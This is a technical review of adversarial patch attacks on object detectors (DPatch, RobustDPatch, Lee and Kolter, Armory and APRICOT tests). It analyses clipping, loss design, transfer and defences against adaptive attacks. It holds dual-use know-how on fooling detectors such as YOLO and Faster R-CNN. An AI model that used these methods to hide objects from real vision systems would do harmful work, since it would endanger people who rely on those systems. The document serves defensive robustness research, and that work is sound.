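Every loss disables the detector it was computed on. On the other detectors, the two losses that use the RPN's outputs do much less damage than the feature loss, and adding the objectness loss to the feature loss makes transfer worse. Li and colleagues suggest that losses on the final predictions overfit to one RPN. This is plausible, but it weakens the idea that the RPN is a common bottleneck, because the feature loss, which transfers better, ignores what the RPN does with the features. SSD and YOLO have no RPN to attack. Li and colleagues argue that these detectors resemble an RPN because they also predict boxes in a single pass, but if so, the objectness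 loss should have transferred to them better than it did.

The image network is a more likely common factor. TransRPN compares its method with DR, an earlier attack that computes its noise on an ordinary image classifier and so involves no proposals. On 224 by 224 pixel images, DR lowered YOLOv3 from 18 to 6 and the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN from 28 to 18, while TransRPN lowered both to 3. Features from a network trained for detection therefore seem to make a better target, especially against Faster R-CNN, but much of the transfer to YOLO does not require a detector.

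Xie and colleagues had found something similar in 2017 when they attacked a detector with noise made for other networks. Noise from a VGG-16 segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel and has no proposals, lowered a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 68.9 to 56.3. Noise from another Faster R-CNN, which had an RPN but a different image network, lowered it only to 66.6. Sharing the image network mattered more here than sharing the proposal stage.

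Huang and colleagues' clothing patterns support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Patterns optimized on the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN cut recognition from 75 to 13 per cent for an SSD built on VGG-16, but only from 99 to 78 per cent for a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN. However, the SSD did almost as badly with patterns from ResNet-101, so it may simply have been easy to fool. A shared image network also does not guarantee transfer. TransRPN's noise from a ResNet-50 RPN lowered the ResNet-50 version of SSD from 42 points to 31, while noise from VGG-16 lowered it to 16.

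A proposal stage might still make a detector easier to attack, even if attacks on it don't transfer. The one direct comparison among these papers suggests otherwise. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, drew thin star-shaped or grid-shaped patches on the objects, changing less than 2 per cent of the pixels, and lowered the class scores of all proposals. They counted an attack as successful if the detector no longer reported anything in the image. The larger star shape succeeded on every image with YOLOv4 and on 79 per cent with Faster R-CNN. With the sparsest grid, the rates were 75 and 15 per cent. (All the rates for single shapes are close to multiples of 1/52, so they may come from only 52 of the 1,000 competition images.)

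Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller receptive fields in their version of Faster R-CNN and to its second stage, which pools features over a whole proposal and so gives a local disturbance less weight. Their attack targeted class scores, so a loss aimed at the RPN might have worked better. But the result counts against the assumption that two-stage detectors are easier to attack than one-stage detectors.

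The proposal stage therefore does not explain well why DPatch transfers between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A disturbance of general image features could carry over between the two detectors, as TransRPN's noise did. But that noise covered the whole image, and the other attacks in this section that used visible patterns placed them on the object. DAG, ShapeShifter, R-AP, TransRPN, DPAttack and the clothing patterns also keep their pixel values within the range of a real image, while DPatch does not.

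## What happened when pixel values were kept valid

Lee and Kolter noticed in 2019 that Liu and colleagues never clip a patch's pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. They called this a "substantial flaw" because a camera could not record the patched images, and they ran DPatch both with and without clipping. All their tests used YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, so they have no results for Faster R-CNN.

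### DPatch with and without clipping

Lee and Kolter took a YOLOv3 already trained on COCO and gave it images of 416 by 416 pixels. They compared DPatch with an attack of their own, which keeps the photograph's true annotations $y$ and changes the patch $\delta$ to make the detector's loss on them as large as possible:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, J(h_\theta(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

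Here $J$ is the loss, $h_\theta$ is the detector, and $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ after a transformation $t$. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. DPatch instead lowers the loss on a false annotation that lists only the patch.

Lee and Kolter trained for 300,000 iterations, starting with a step size of 0.1, and kept the best of five random starts. In the first test, they clipped neither method's patch and fixed a patch of 120 by 120 pixels in the top left corner. In the second, they clipped both patches after every update, placed them anywhere in the image, scaled them to between 80 and 120 pixels, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and varied their brightness. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent, when the evaluation ignores boxes below a given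 confidence.

| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Lee and Kolter, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 0.25 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 0.05 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The unclipped DPatch did roughly what Liu and colleagues had reported. Lee and Kolter compare their result with an mAP of 3.4 for the original untargeted attack on YOLO. That figure is the average of the class values in the DPatch paper, although the paper itself gives the mAP as 0.00. The match is loose because Lee and Kolter's patch covered 8.3 per cent of the image, about ten times the share of a default DPatch, but it supports their claim that the original patches were unclipped.

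The unclipped columns are weak evidence of what a sticker could do. Lee and Kolter's own unclipped attack brought mAP close to zero in about 5,000 iterations. With a step size of 0.1, that many iterations can move a colour value by up to 500 times the distance from black to white.

With clipping, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's score by 15.8 points at the lowest threshold. Lee and Kolter call this only marginally better than a random image but give no score for one. Some of the 15.8 points must come from patches that landed on objects, so the effect on objects elsewhere in the image was smaller.

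The two tests differed in more than clipping. A patch that has to work at any position, at several sizes and in different light is harder to train than one that stays in the corner, and this could also have weakened DPatch. In a later experiment on YOLOv2, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues clipped a DPatch that stayed in one corner throughout training, and it was also weak (*Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, 2022). Clipping therefore seems to be enough to remove most of DPatch's effect, at least for YOLO.

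### Why the false annotation may be a poor target

Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's loss causes the problem. The patch is the only object in the false annotation, and its centre lies in a single cell of YOLO's grid, so the box responsible for that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognizes the patch, the loss is already low, and detecting the car and the pedestrian as well adds little to it. In their experiments, YOLOv3 often detected the patch with high confidence and still detected everything else.

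The detector's training rules fit this account. According to *YOLOv3* (2018), the paper that introduced the detector, training assigns one predicted box to each labelled object. Only the assigned boxes incur a loss for position or class. The others incur just an objectness loss, or no loss if they overlap a labelled object by more than 0.5. When the patch is the only labelled object, a box on the car can therefore raise the loss only through its objectness.

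How much a detection of the car raises the loss depends on whether the code sums or averages the losses of the boxes. If the annotation calls the car background, a box on it with an objectness of 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6. In a sum over all boxes, this would count as much as failing to detect the patch, where an objectness of 0.01 also gives a loss of 4.6. But YOLOv3 predicts 10,647 boxes for an image of this size, so averaging over the background boxes would shrink the car's contribution to about 0.0004, and suppressing the car would barely lower the loss. Lee and Kolter do not specify which method they used.

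Their explanation cannot be complete, because DPatch used the same loss in the unclipped test and lowered the detector's score to 9.21. Perhaps unlimited pixel values let the training reduce even the small remaining terms of the loss. Or perhaps the values grew so large while the patch was becoming recognizable that they disturbed the rest of the detector. Either way, the loss better explains why DPatch did worse than Lee and Kolter's attack under equal conditions than why clipping weakened DPatch so much.

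Lee and Kolter's argument applies almost unchanged to the RPN of Faster R-CNN, where anchors on the car also enter the loss only through their objectness, and random sampling leaves most of them out of any one iteration. YOLO has no equivalent of Faster R-CNN's detection head, and whether the argument applies there depends on how the head's code treats proposals far from the patch. If it counts them as background, the class loss on the car remains even after the detector has recognized the patch. If it leaves them out, the argument applies in full.

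Their argument also assumes that the detector learns nothing harder than to accept a fairly large patch as an object. Liu and colleagues' default patch is much smaller than the RPN's smallest anchor, so its own loss may stay high throughout training, and most of the gradient would then go toward getting the patch detected. A clipped DPatch would probably be weak against Faster R-CNN too, unless the head's class loss makes up for it. Lee and Kolter did not test this. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, attacked Faster R-CNN, but with Lee and Kolter's method, not DPatch.

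### False detections on the patch

Lee and Kolter's own clipped patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 13.8. This doesn't by itself show that a valid patch can hide objects all over an image, because mAP also falls when the detector finds all the real objects but reports false ones on the patch. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. To correct for it, they evaluated only photographs in which no object of the class in question overlaps the patch, and they deleted every false detection on the patch before calculating AP. Any remaining drop in AP must come from the rest of the image.

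Labarbarie and colleagues used this method to compare DPatch, Lee and Kolter's attack and an attack by Saha and colleagues. The detector was YOLOv2 and the photographs came from Pascal VOC. Each patch started out black and covered 100 by 100 pixels near the top left corner of a 416 by 416 image. They trained all three patches for 100,000 iterations with clipping. They note that clipping also prevents infinite values, which suggests how far unclipped pixels can drift. They then repeated the evaluation with a second YOLO with different weights, and with the patch moved to the bottom right corner. All values are AP for the class "person", in per cent.

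| Test | Patch | No patch | With patch | With patch, false detections on it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | DPatch | 76.13 | 71.42 | 75.01 |
| As trained | Lee and Kolter | 76.13 | 10.56 | 74.36 |
| As trained | Saha and colleagues | 76.13 | 59.36 | 59.47 |
| Second YOLO | DPatch | 76.13 | 73.34 | 75.25 |
| Second YOLO | Lee and Kolter | 76.13 | 60.35 | 75.42 |
| Second YOLO | Saha and colleagues | 76.13 | 75.55 | 75.55 |
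| Patch moved | DPatch | 80.01 | 70.61 | 77.87 |
| Patch moved | Lee and Kolter | 80.01 | 53.02 | 78.73 |
| Patch moved | Saha and colleagues | 80.01 | 74.28 | 75.87 |

As trained, Lee and Kolter's patch lowered YOLOv2's score by 65.6 points. Labarbarie and colleagues recovered 63.8 of those points by removing the false detections of people on the patch. The other 1.8 points were lost because the detector missed real people or ranked them lower. DPatch lowered the score by only 4.7 points, of which false detections account for 3.6. A car that relied on this detector would detect a pedestrian who is not there and might brake for no reason, but it would still detect nearly all of the real ones.

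Lee and Kolter's loss makes false detections on the patch likely. They argue that the loss grows most when the detector misses real objects, but it also grows with every box the detector reports where nothing is annotated. At this image size, YOLOv2 predicts five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. A patch measuring 100 by 100 pixels covers about ten cells, so about 49 boxes lie on it. Each real person has only one assigned box, which may be hundreds of pixels away, so it is easier to raise the loss by creating false people on the patch than by hiding real ones.

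Labarbarie and colleagues' maps of YOLOv2's average objectness are consistent with this. With both DPatch and Lee and Kolter's patch, high values are concentrated on the patch. Liu and colleagues had used similar maps to argue that the patch draws the detector's attention away from the real objects. But YOLOv2 still drew boxes around the people elsewhere in the picture, as well as on the patch, so high objectness on a patch is poor evidence that the detector has missed anything.

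Saha and colleagues designed their patch to avoid causing false detections. It was meant to lower the probability of one chosen class where objects of that class appear, without changing objectness. In Labarbarie and colleagues' maps, the patch still reduced objectness nearby, and it pushed the probability of "person" towards zero in almost a quarter of the image. The 16.7-point fall it caused came almost entirely from lost or downgraded detections of people. A clipped patch can therefore have a real contextual effect on YOLOv2, but the DPatch loss produced little of this effect.

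In their own tests Saha and colleagues trained one such patch for each of the 20 Pascal VOC classes and applied it to photographs it had not seen in training. The average AP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.85 to 56.24 with false detections on the patch removed. The classes differed a great deal:

| Class | No patch | With the patch for that class |
|---|---|---|
| aeroplane | 79.25 | 29.66 |
| train | 87.59 | 42.07 |
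| person | 75.41 | 65.20 |
| dining table | 77.39 | 77.12 |

Saha and colleagues do not explain the spread. Aeroplanes and trains tend to appear in typical surroundings, such as sky or track, so the detector may rely more on the background to recognize them.

When they fitted a patch to each photograph separately, a plain white square or a square of random noise in the same place had no measurable effect, so the attack depended on the patch's pattern. They also built a version of YOLOv2 whose later layers use only one position at a time, which shrinks the receptive field. It was a worse detector, with a mean AP of 59.55, but the patches did not lower its score, which was 59.57 under attack. This is direct evidence that a patch's distant effects depend on the receptive field.

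One of their experiments comes close to what DPatch is supposed to do. They placed a patch in the corner of each photograph, clipped it to valid pixel values, and optimised it for 2,000 iterations solely to push objectness scores below the detection threshold. YOLOv2's mean AP fell from 76.04 to 58.49. A patch with valid pixels can thus lower objectness on objects it does not touch, though these patches covered almost 6 per cent of the picture and each worked only on the photograph it was fitted to.

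### Whether real objects disappear

Labarbarie and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in Lee and Kolter's paper. Lee and Kolter printed their clipped patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam running YOLOv3, and the boxes on other objects vanished from the screen, which false detections on the patch cannot explain. The demonstration consists of pictures and a video, without any counts. Lee and Kolter report that the patch had less influence on objects further away, and that at the side of the picture it had to be larger to suppress distant objects. It also failed against objects that the detector was sufficiently confident about.

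The confidence threshold may account for part of the disagreement. Labarbarie and colleagues counted every box with a confidence above 0.0005. If a patch halved the confidence of every detection outside itself, the order of those detections would stay the same, so AP would hardly change once the false boxes on the patch were removed. But Lee and Kolter give 0.5 as the usual threshold for real-time detection, and a display using that threshold would show none of these detections.

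Lee and Kolter's scores at the threshold of 0.5 also suggest that YOLOv3 lost real objects. With their clipped patch, none of the 80 COCO classes had an AP above 23.06, whereas the best class had 79.53 without the patch. If the evaluation gives each box only one class, false boxes on the patch could produce this result only by appearing with high confidence in dozens of classes. Patches that covered objects will account for some of the loss, but a square that fills 4 to 8 per cent of the image cannot cover most objects.

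Lee and Kolter also trained for three times as many iterations, on COCO, with random patch positions and sizes, while Labarbarie and colleagues kept the patch in one place. YOLOv3 is a deeper network than YOLOv2, so each of its detections may depend on more of the surrounding image. Nobody has run both versions of the training on both detectors with the false detections removed, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

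Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, provide the better evidence on YOLOv3, because false detections count against the attack in their measure. They counted the objects detected in each COCO photograph with an adversarial patch, $n_i^{adv}$, and with a plain white square of the same size in the same place, $n_i^{white}$. Over $N$ photographs, the success rate is

$$ASR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_i^{adv}}{n_i^{white}}\right).$$

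If YOLOv3 finds eight objects in a photograph with the white square and two with the adversarial patch, the photograph scores 75 per cent. If the detector also reported three false objects on the patch, the score would be only 37.5 per cent. The white square controls for objects that a patch hides completely, but not for those it covers in part, which the detector might still recognize behind a white square and miss behind an adversarial patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues let patches overlap objects, so their success rates do not measure only contextual effects.

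With a confidence threshold of 0.5, patches of 100 by 100 pixels placed at random suppressed 73.5 per cent of YOLOv3's detections in the best version of the training, in which each photograph in a batch had the patch in a different place. The loss minimizes the objectness of every box in the image and has no term for detecting the patch. DPatch is also optimized to make the detector find nothing in the rest of the image, but it has the second objective of making the detector confidently detect the patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues left out that second objective and got a strong attack, as one would expect if Lee and Kolter are right about what limits DPatch.

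In a preliminary test on eight photographs, patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels never suppressed more than half of the detections, while those of 100 by 100 suppressed over 90 per cent. A 60-pixel patch covered 2 per cent of the photograph in this test, whereas a default DPatch covers less than 1 per cent of a typical photograph. The test was very small, but nothing in it suggests that a valid patch of DPatch's size could come near the results of the DPatch paper.

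Pavlitskaya and colleagues also repeated the same training run with ten random seeds, which Liu and colleagues had not done. The success rates differed by up to 3.75 percentage points. If patches for Faster R-CNN vary about as much, chance alone would not explain why mAP was 33 points higher with the "boat" patch than with the "cow" patch, though unclipped training may well be less stable.

### Moving the patch

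Liu and colleagues had tested each patch only in the placement it was trained for. Labarbarie and colleagues moved patches trained for the top left corner to the bottom right.

Moving the patch required new photographs, because people must not overlap it, so the results after the move should be compared with the new set's clean AP of 80.01. With false detections removed, Saha and colleagues' patch lowered YOLOv2's AP by 16.7 points in its original corner and 4.1 in the other. Lee and Kolter's patch still produced many false detections of people after the move, but far fewer than before. DPatch lowered AP more after the move, by 9.4 points compared with 4.7, and most of the drop again came from false detections. The difference may only reflect the new photographs.

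Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patches on YOLOv3 were even more sensitive to position. A patch trained in the centre of the image suppressed 95 per cent of detections there, but only around 18 per cent when moved by as little as one pixel. Such a small shift changes the patch's alignment with the feature map's grid but cannot change which objects the patch can reach. Training in a single position covers only one alignment. Random placement during training made the attack about 20 points weaker at the ideal position but usable elsewhere.

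A patch that fails when shifted by one pixel is useless to an attacker with a sticker. This sensitivity to position also casts some doubt on tests that train and evaluate a patch in the same corner, as most of those in the DPatch paper did. The exception is the randomly placed "bike" patch, which reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to about a third of its original value.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured how the effect fades with distance. They generated a patch for YOLOv3 with Lee and Kolter's method and tested it in a single indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They pasted the patch into the image of the scene at many positions and recorded the detector's confidence in the tennis racket, which avoided the problem of false detections. The patch suppressed detection of the racket at close range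 but lost its effect once the gap between the patch and the racket's bounding box reached about 400 pixels.

If the picture came from the 720p camera that Schack and colleagues mainly used, 400 pixels is a little under a third of its width. The patch was a quarter of the width, so it worked over a distance not much greater than its own size. The racket was the hardest object in the scene to hide, which they attribute to the small number of rackets in COCO. The patch might hide other objects at a greater distance.

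The printed version of the patch was sensitive to more than distance:

- Turning it by more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture removed its effect, although it tolerated tilts of up to 40 degrees around the other two axes.
- In overexposed pictures, YOLOv3 scored as well with the patch as without it.
- Under some coloured light the printed patch failed while a digital imitation of the same light left it effective. In one case mAP was 0.4 with the real lamp and 0.14 with the imitation.

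An mAP computed from six objects in one room is a rough measure, and Schack and colleagues did not test outdoors. Still, the distance they found agrees well with Lee and Kolter's webcam results.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues had trouble with printed patches too. Patches trained only with changes of position never pushed an object's confidence below 0.5, so no objects disappeared from the detector's output. After they added changes of colour, brightness, rotation and size to the training, the average success rate was 56.1 per cent with random placement. They mention only COCO images in describing these runs, so the figure may not come from photographs of printed patches.

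### The released code

All of these tests used some version of YOLO, and the code published by Liu and colleagues may have contributed to that. Its installation instructions require PyTorch 0.4.0, a neural network library, along with YOLO weights and the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. They do not appear to list any code or weights for Faster R-CNN. Anyone repeating the Faster R-CNN experiments would have to rebuild them from the paper, which does not specify the step size, the sampling limits of the detection head or, probably, the image network under attack.

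*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still repeats the original numbers. Its table of earlier attacks lists DPatch with a fall from 65.70 to 0.00 on Pascal VOC 2007. Both numbers are for YOLO, and the 0.00 is the misprinted average. The table labels the attack "digital-only" and classes it as white-box, although Liu and colleagues called it "black-box".

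## Later tests on Faster R-CNN

The clipped tests of DPatch described so far all used YOLO. Researchers have since attacked Faster R-CNN with patches too. However, several of the best-known tests used an attack that has the same name as DPatch but a different objective.

### DPatch and RobustDPatch

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes two attacks called DPatch, after Liu and colleagues' method, and RobustDPatch. Hartnett and colleagues, who used the library, identify RobustDPatch as Lee and Kolter's attack. Unlike Liu and colleagues' 2018 attack, RobustDPatch raises the loss on the objects in the photograph and clips the pixel values.

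In the version that Hartnett and colleagues describe, the code first runs the detector on the clean photograph and uses its output as the annotation of those objects. The attacker therefore needs no labelled photographs, but the annotation includes the detector's mistakes. The attack also tries to suppress false detections, such as a shadow reported as a car, and gains nothing from keeping a real truck hidden if the detector had already missed it.

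RobustDPatch therefore does not test whether the 2018 result replicates, however much it lowers accuracy. A replication would have to lower the loss on the false annotation, leave the pixels unclipped, and train a single patch for all photographs over about 200,000 iterations. A run of the toolbox's DPatch counts as a replication only if it meets these conditions.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also contains an attack called AdversarialPatch, which extends Brown and colleagues' sticker. According to the toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation, the patch starts as a uniform mid-range colour and can be used for targeted or untargeted attacks.

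### Simulated streets and overhead views

Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences, has published results for RobustDPatch and AdversarialPatch on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The tables in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* omit the detector's name. It is probably Faster R-CNN, because Armory supplied the Faster R-CNN that Liu, Levine and colleagues attacked on satellite images in *Segment and Complete* (2021).

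These are the results for undefended models that receive only a colour image:

| Scenes | Attack | mAP, per cent | Real objects missed, per cent | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 31 development images | none | 76 | 19 | 4.0 |
| Street, 31 development images | RobustDPatch | 68 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Street, 31 development images | AdversarialPatch | 54 | 32 | 22.2 |
| Street, 20 test images | none | 79 | 16 | 4.1 |
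| Street, 20 test images | RobustDPatch | 72 | 32 | 4.8 |
| Street, 20 test images | AdversarialPatch | 38 | 40 | 42.6 |
| Overhead, 20 development images | none | 65 | 29 | 3.1 |
| Overhead, 20 development images | RobustDPatch | 43 | 40 | 16.9 |
| Overhead, 20 development images | AdversarialPatch | 5 | 80 | 56.1 |

AP can fall because the detector misses objects or because it reports false ones, and the last two columns help to separate these effects. On the street scenes, RobustDPatch added fewer than one false detection per image, so its modest effect on mAP came mainly from missed objects. AdversarialPatch made the detector miss only 8 per cent more of the objects in these scenes than RobustDPatch did, yet its mAP was 34 points lower, so most of that gap must come from its 43 false detections per image. AdversarialPatch made the detector miss most of the real objects only on the overhead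 scenes.

Armory also counts real objects that the detector finds but mislabels. These never made up more than 6 per cent of the total, with or without a patch. The attacks made the detector miss objects and add boxes, but they hardly changed any labels.

In the street test images, RobustDPatch raised the share of missed objects from 16 to 32 per cent but lowered mAP by only 7 points. This may be because objects detected below some confidence threshold count as missed, while those detections still contribute to AP. If so, a driver-assistance system with a fixed threshold would miss more objects than the mAP suggests.

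The amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference between the two attacks. RobustDPatch ran for 2,000 iterations with a step size of 0.002, and AdversarialPatch for 1,000 with a step size of 0.003. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, either attack had enough steps to take a pixel from black to white about three times over.

Models that also receive a depth image were more accurate on the street scenes, and AdversarialPatch was again the stronger attack. On the street test images, AdversarialPatch lowered mAP from 90 to 50 per cent, while RobustDPatch lowered it to 81. On the overhead development images, AdversarialPatch lowered mAP from 66 to 14 per cent, and RobustDPatch lowered it to 59.

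All of these numbers come from 31 images or fewer, so a few difficult scenes could shift them by several points. The tables include no untrained patch for comparison and do not show where the missed objects were. The patch may have partly covered some of those objects, so the share of missed objects does not measure a contextual effect.

Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, which also does not name its detector, compares RobustDPatch with masked PGD in targeted attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for taking clipped steps along the sign of the gradient, as in Lee and Kolter's attack. The mask restricts the changes to the patch. Masked PGD achieved the attacker's chosen result in 99 per cent of cases and RobustDPatch in 56 per cent.

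The test size was 100, so the 56 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. The gap between the attacks is far larger than that, but RobustDPatch's success rates for different patch sizes differ by at most ten points: 51 per cent with small patches, 61 per cent with medium ones and 55 per cent with large ones.

### A stronger gradient attack

Liu, Levine and colleagues provide better evidence of how vulnerable Faster R-CNN is to patches with valid pixels. For COCO photographs, they used a standard pretrained model with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid, which gives the RPN feature maps at several resolutions. Anchors in this design usually start at 32 pixels, compared with 128 in the 2015 detector, so they fit a small patch much better.

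Their PGD attack increases the detector's total loss on the true annotations while keeping the patched image's pixel values between 0 and 1. It optimises a new patch for each image, at a random location, in 200 steps. On 1,000 COCO photographs, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 49.0 per cent to 19.8 per cent with a 75 by 75 pixel patch, 14.4 per cent with a 100 by 100 patch, and 9.9 per cent with a 125 by 125 patch. These patches cover about 2, 3 and 5 per cent of a 640 by 480 pixel photograph.

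A patch can therefore do great damage to Faster R-CNN without extreme pixel values. But as Liu, Levine and colleagues point out, a patch fitted to one photograph at one position is far easier to make than one that works on every photograph. The fall in mAP combines false detections and missed objects, both of which appear in their example pictures, with the effect of randomly placed patches covering parts of some objects.

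They also tested their defence against DPatch, an attack not used in its training. With the defence in place, Faster R-CNN kept more than 40 per cent mAP on COCO and more than 21 per cent on xView, a satellite image dataset where it scores 27.2 without an attack. For SSD, a one-stage detector, they give the following scores on COCO, where MIM is a gradient attack that adds momentum to its steps.

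| Attack on SSD | Defence | 75 × 75 | 100 × 100 | 125 × 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | none | 21.5 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| DPatch | patch removal | 39.9 | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| MIM | none | 17.6 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| MIM | patch removal | 37.9 | 38.5 | 35.0 |

SSD scores 44.5 on clean photographs, so DPatch removed more than half of its accuracy. Clipped DPatch patches had a far smaller effect on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, but under very different conditions. The SSD run lasted 200 iterations, a thousandth of the original training, and its patches were presumably fitted to individual images like the others in the paper. Extreme pixel values are unlikely to explain the larger drop, because even without clipping, 200 signed steps of 0.01 can move a colour value by at most 2, twice the distance from black to white.

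DPatch was also the weaker attack on SSD, where MIM did 4 to 7 points more damage at each size. The gap was much larger in the tests that used one patch for all photographs.

### Why stopping a weak attack proves little

The defence in *Segment and Complete* finds the patch and blacks it out before the detector processes the image. A separate network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and a second step extends the marked area to a full square. Liu, Levine and colleagues compared this with simpler defences in two tests. In the first, the attacker optimized the patch against Faster R-CNN alone. In the second, the attack was adaptive and took the defence into account.

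JPEG compression shows why the second test matters. Compressing an image removes fine detail, including some of the patch's pattern, but it involves rounding, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. The adaptive attack runs the real compression and then computes the gradient as if the compression had returned its input unchanged. This approximation was enough to defeat the defence. The table gives Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO with patches of 100 by 100 pixels:

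| Defence | No attack | Attack on the detector only | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| smoothing of sharp local changes | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| training on attacked images | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| patch removal | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression restored two thirds of the lost accuracy against the weaker attack but only about a tenth against the adaptive attack, so testing only the weaker attack would overstate its effectiveness. Patch removal remained effective in both tests, although a better adaptive attack might still defeat it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences.

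DPatch is a poor test of a defence. If its pixel values are not clipped to the valid range, saving the patched picture as an ordinary image file would clip them and might remove most of the effect. If they are clipped and one patch has to work on all photographs, the attack may do so little damage that an undefended detector looks almost as robust as a defended one.

In Armory's street tests, JPEG compression, the defence for colour images, was tested only against RobustDPatch, the weaker attack. It could not be tested against AdversarialPatch because the compression was not fully differentiable in Armory's software. Even against RobustDPatch, the defence did not help on the test images, where mAP fell from 74 to 64 per cent with compression and from 79 to 72 per cent without it.

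### Printed patches

Liu, Levine and colleagues also tested their defence on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. Other researchers had made the patches using three detectors, with each patch targeting one of ten COCO classes. Without the defence, Faster R-CNN detected the target class on the patch in 11 of the 138 development photographs (7.97 per cent). With it, the number fell to three. The criterion was lenient, requiring a confidence above 30 per cent and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. It measures only whether the patch produces a false detection, not whether any real object goes undetected.

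Hartnett and colleagues tried to hide vehicles from a drone by attacking four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO, and three were trained further on overhead images from xView, the aerial car dataset COWC, and OATML, a set of drone pictures of a military vehicle in the desert. For each version, they used RobustDPatch with clipping, generally for 150,000 iterations, to make one patch of 160 by 160 pixels and one of 320 by 320.

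The patches were very effective when pasted into images digitally. The table gives mAP and mean recall in per cent, both averaged over COCO's IoU thresholds. It omits the version trained only on COCO, which scored zero even on clean overhead images.

| Patch | xView: mAP / recall | COWC: mAP / recall | OATML: mAP / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 / 12 | 45 / 62 | 71 / 77 |
| 160 pixels, untrained | 4 / 11 | 40 / 56 | 71 / 76 |
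| 160 pixels, trained | 0 / 0 | 19 / 49 | 14 / 74 |
| 320 pixels, untrained | 3 / 7 | 27 / 38 | 71 / 76 |
| 320 pixels, trained | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 73 |

The OATML results show how misleading mAP can be. The large patch lowered mAP from 71 to 2 per cent, similar to the near-total failure in the DPatch paper, but lowered recall only from 77 to 73 per cent. Faster R-CNN still found nearly as many vehicles as before, but confident false detections ranked far above the correct ones.

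On COWC, recall fell to 1 per cent with the large patch. The patch may have hidden the cars from the detector, but false boxes can also lower recall, because COCO's rules count only the 100 most confident detections per image and many false boxes can push correct ones off the list. Part of the loss came from covering the cars, since an untrained patch of the same size lowered recall from 62 to 38 per cent.

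Hartnett and colleagues also tracked the four parts of Faster R-CNN's loss while training the patches. The head's class loss rose most in relative terms. The RPN's objectness loss also rose substantially, but in every version except OATML its increase was about a third as large. The RPN's box loss hardly changed, and the final box loss fell.

One would expect this pattern from false detections. A box on the patch counts as background under the annotations, so it raises the objectness loss in the RPN and the class loss in the head. It adds nothing to either box loss, because only boxes matched to an object count there. The final box loss may have fallen because boxes on the patch displaced proposals on real vehicles, leaving fewer proposals to contribute to that loss. Hartnett and colleagues did not test this.

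Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the printed patches worked as intended. They put 4-foot squares of paper on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and a drone filmed the scene in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. In the frames they show, the detector produces no false detections on the patch and still detects the Jeep, usually as some kind of truck.

They ruled out some simple explanations. The digital patches still worked when pasted into images of the desert, and close-up phone pictures of the printed patches did produce false detections. They suspect scale was the main problem. In xView, where one pixel spans 30 centimetres, a 160-pixel patch covers a square 48 metres wide, while the printed patch measured 1.2 metres. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect entirely.

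Hartnett and colleagues' failure with printed patches is evidence against a practical threat to overhead detectors, but not much evidence about the 2018 objective, which they never tested. They used random resizing for only one patch, and it did not solve the problem. They used none of Lee and Kolter's other variations, so their patches were less prepared for real conditions than the attack allows.

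### The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues published the first large benchmark of patch defences in 2025. It contains 94,000 images and covers 11 detectors and 13 attacks, but not DPatch. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, only one of the attacks, the camouflage patterns of Huang and colleagues, targets the RPN. Zheng and colleagues ran that attack on YOLOv3, which has no RPN.

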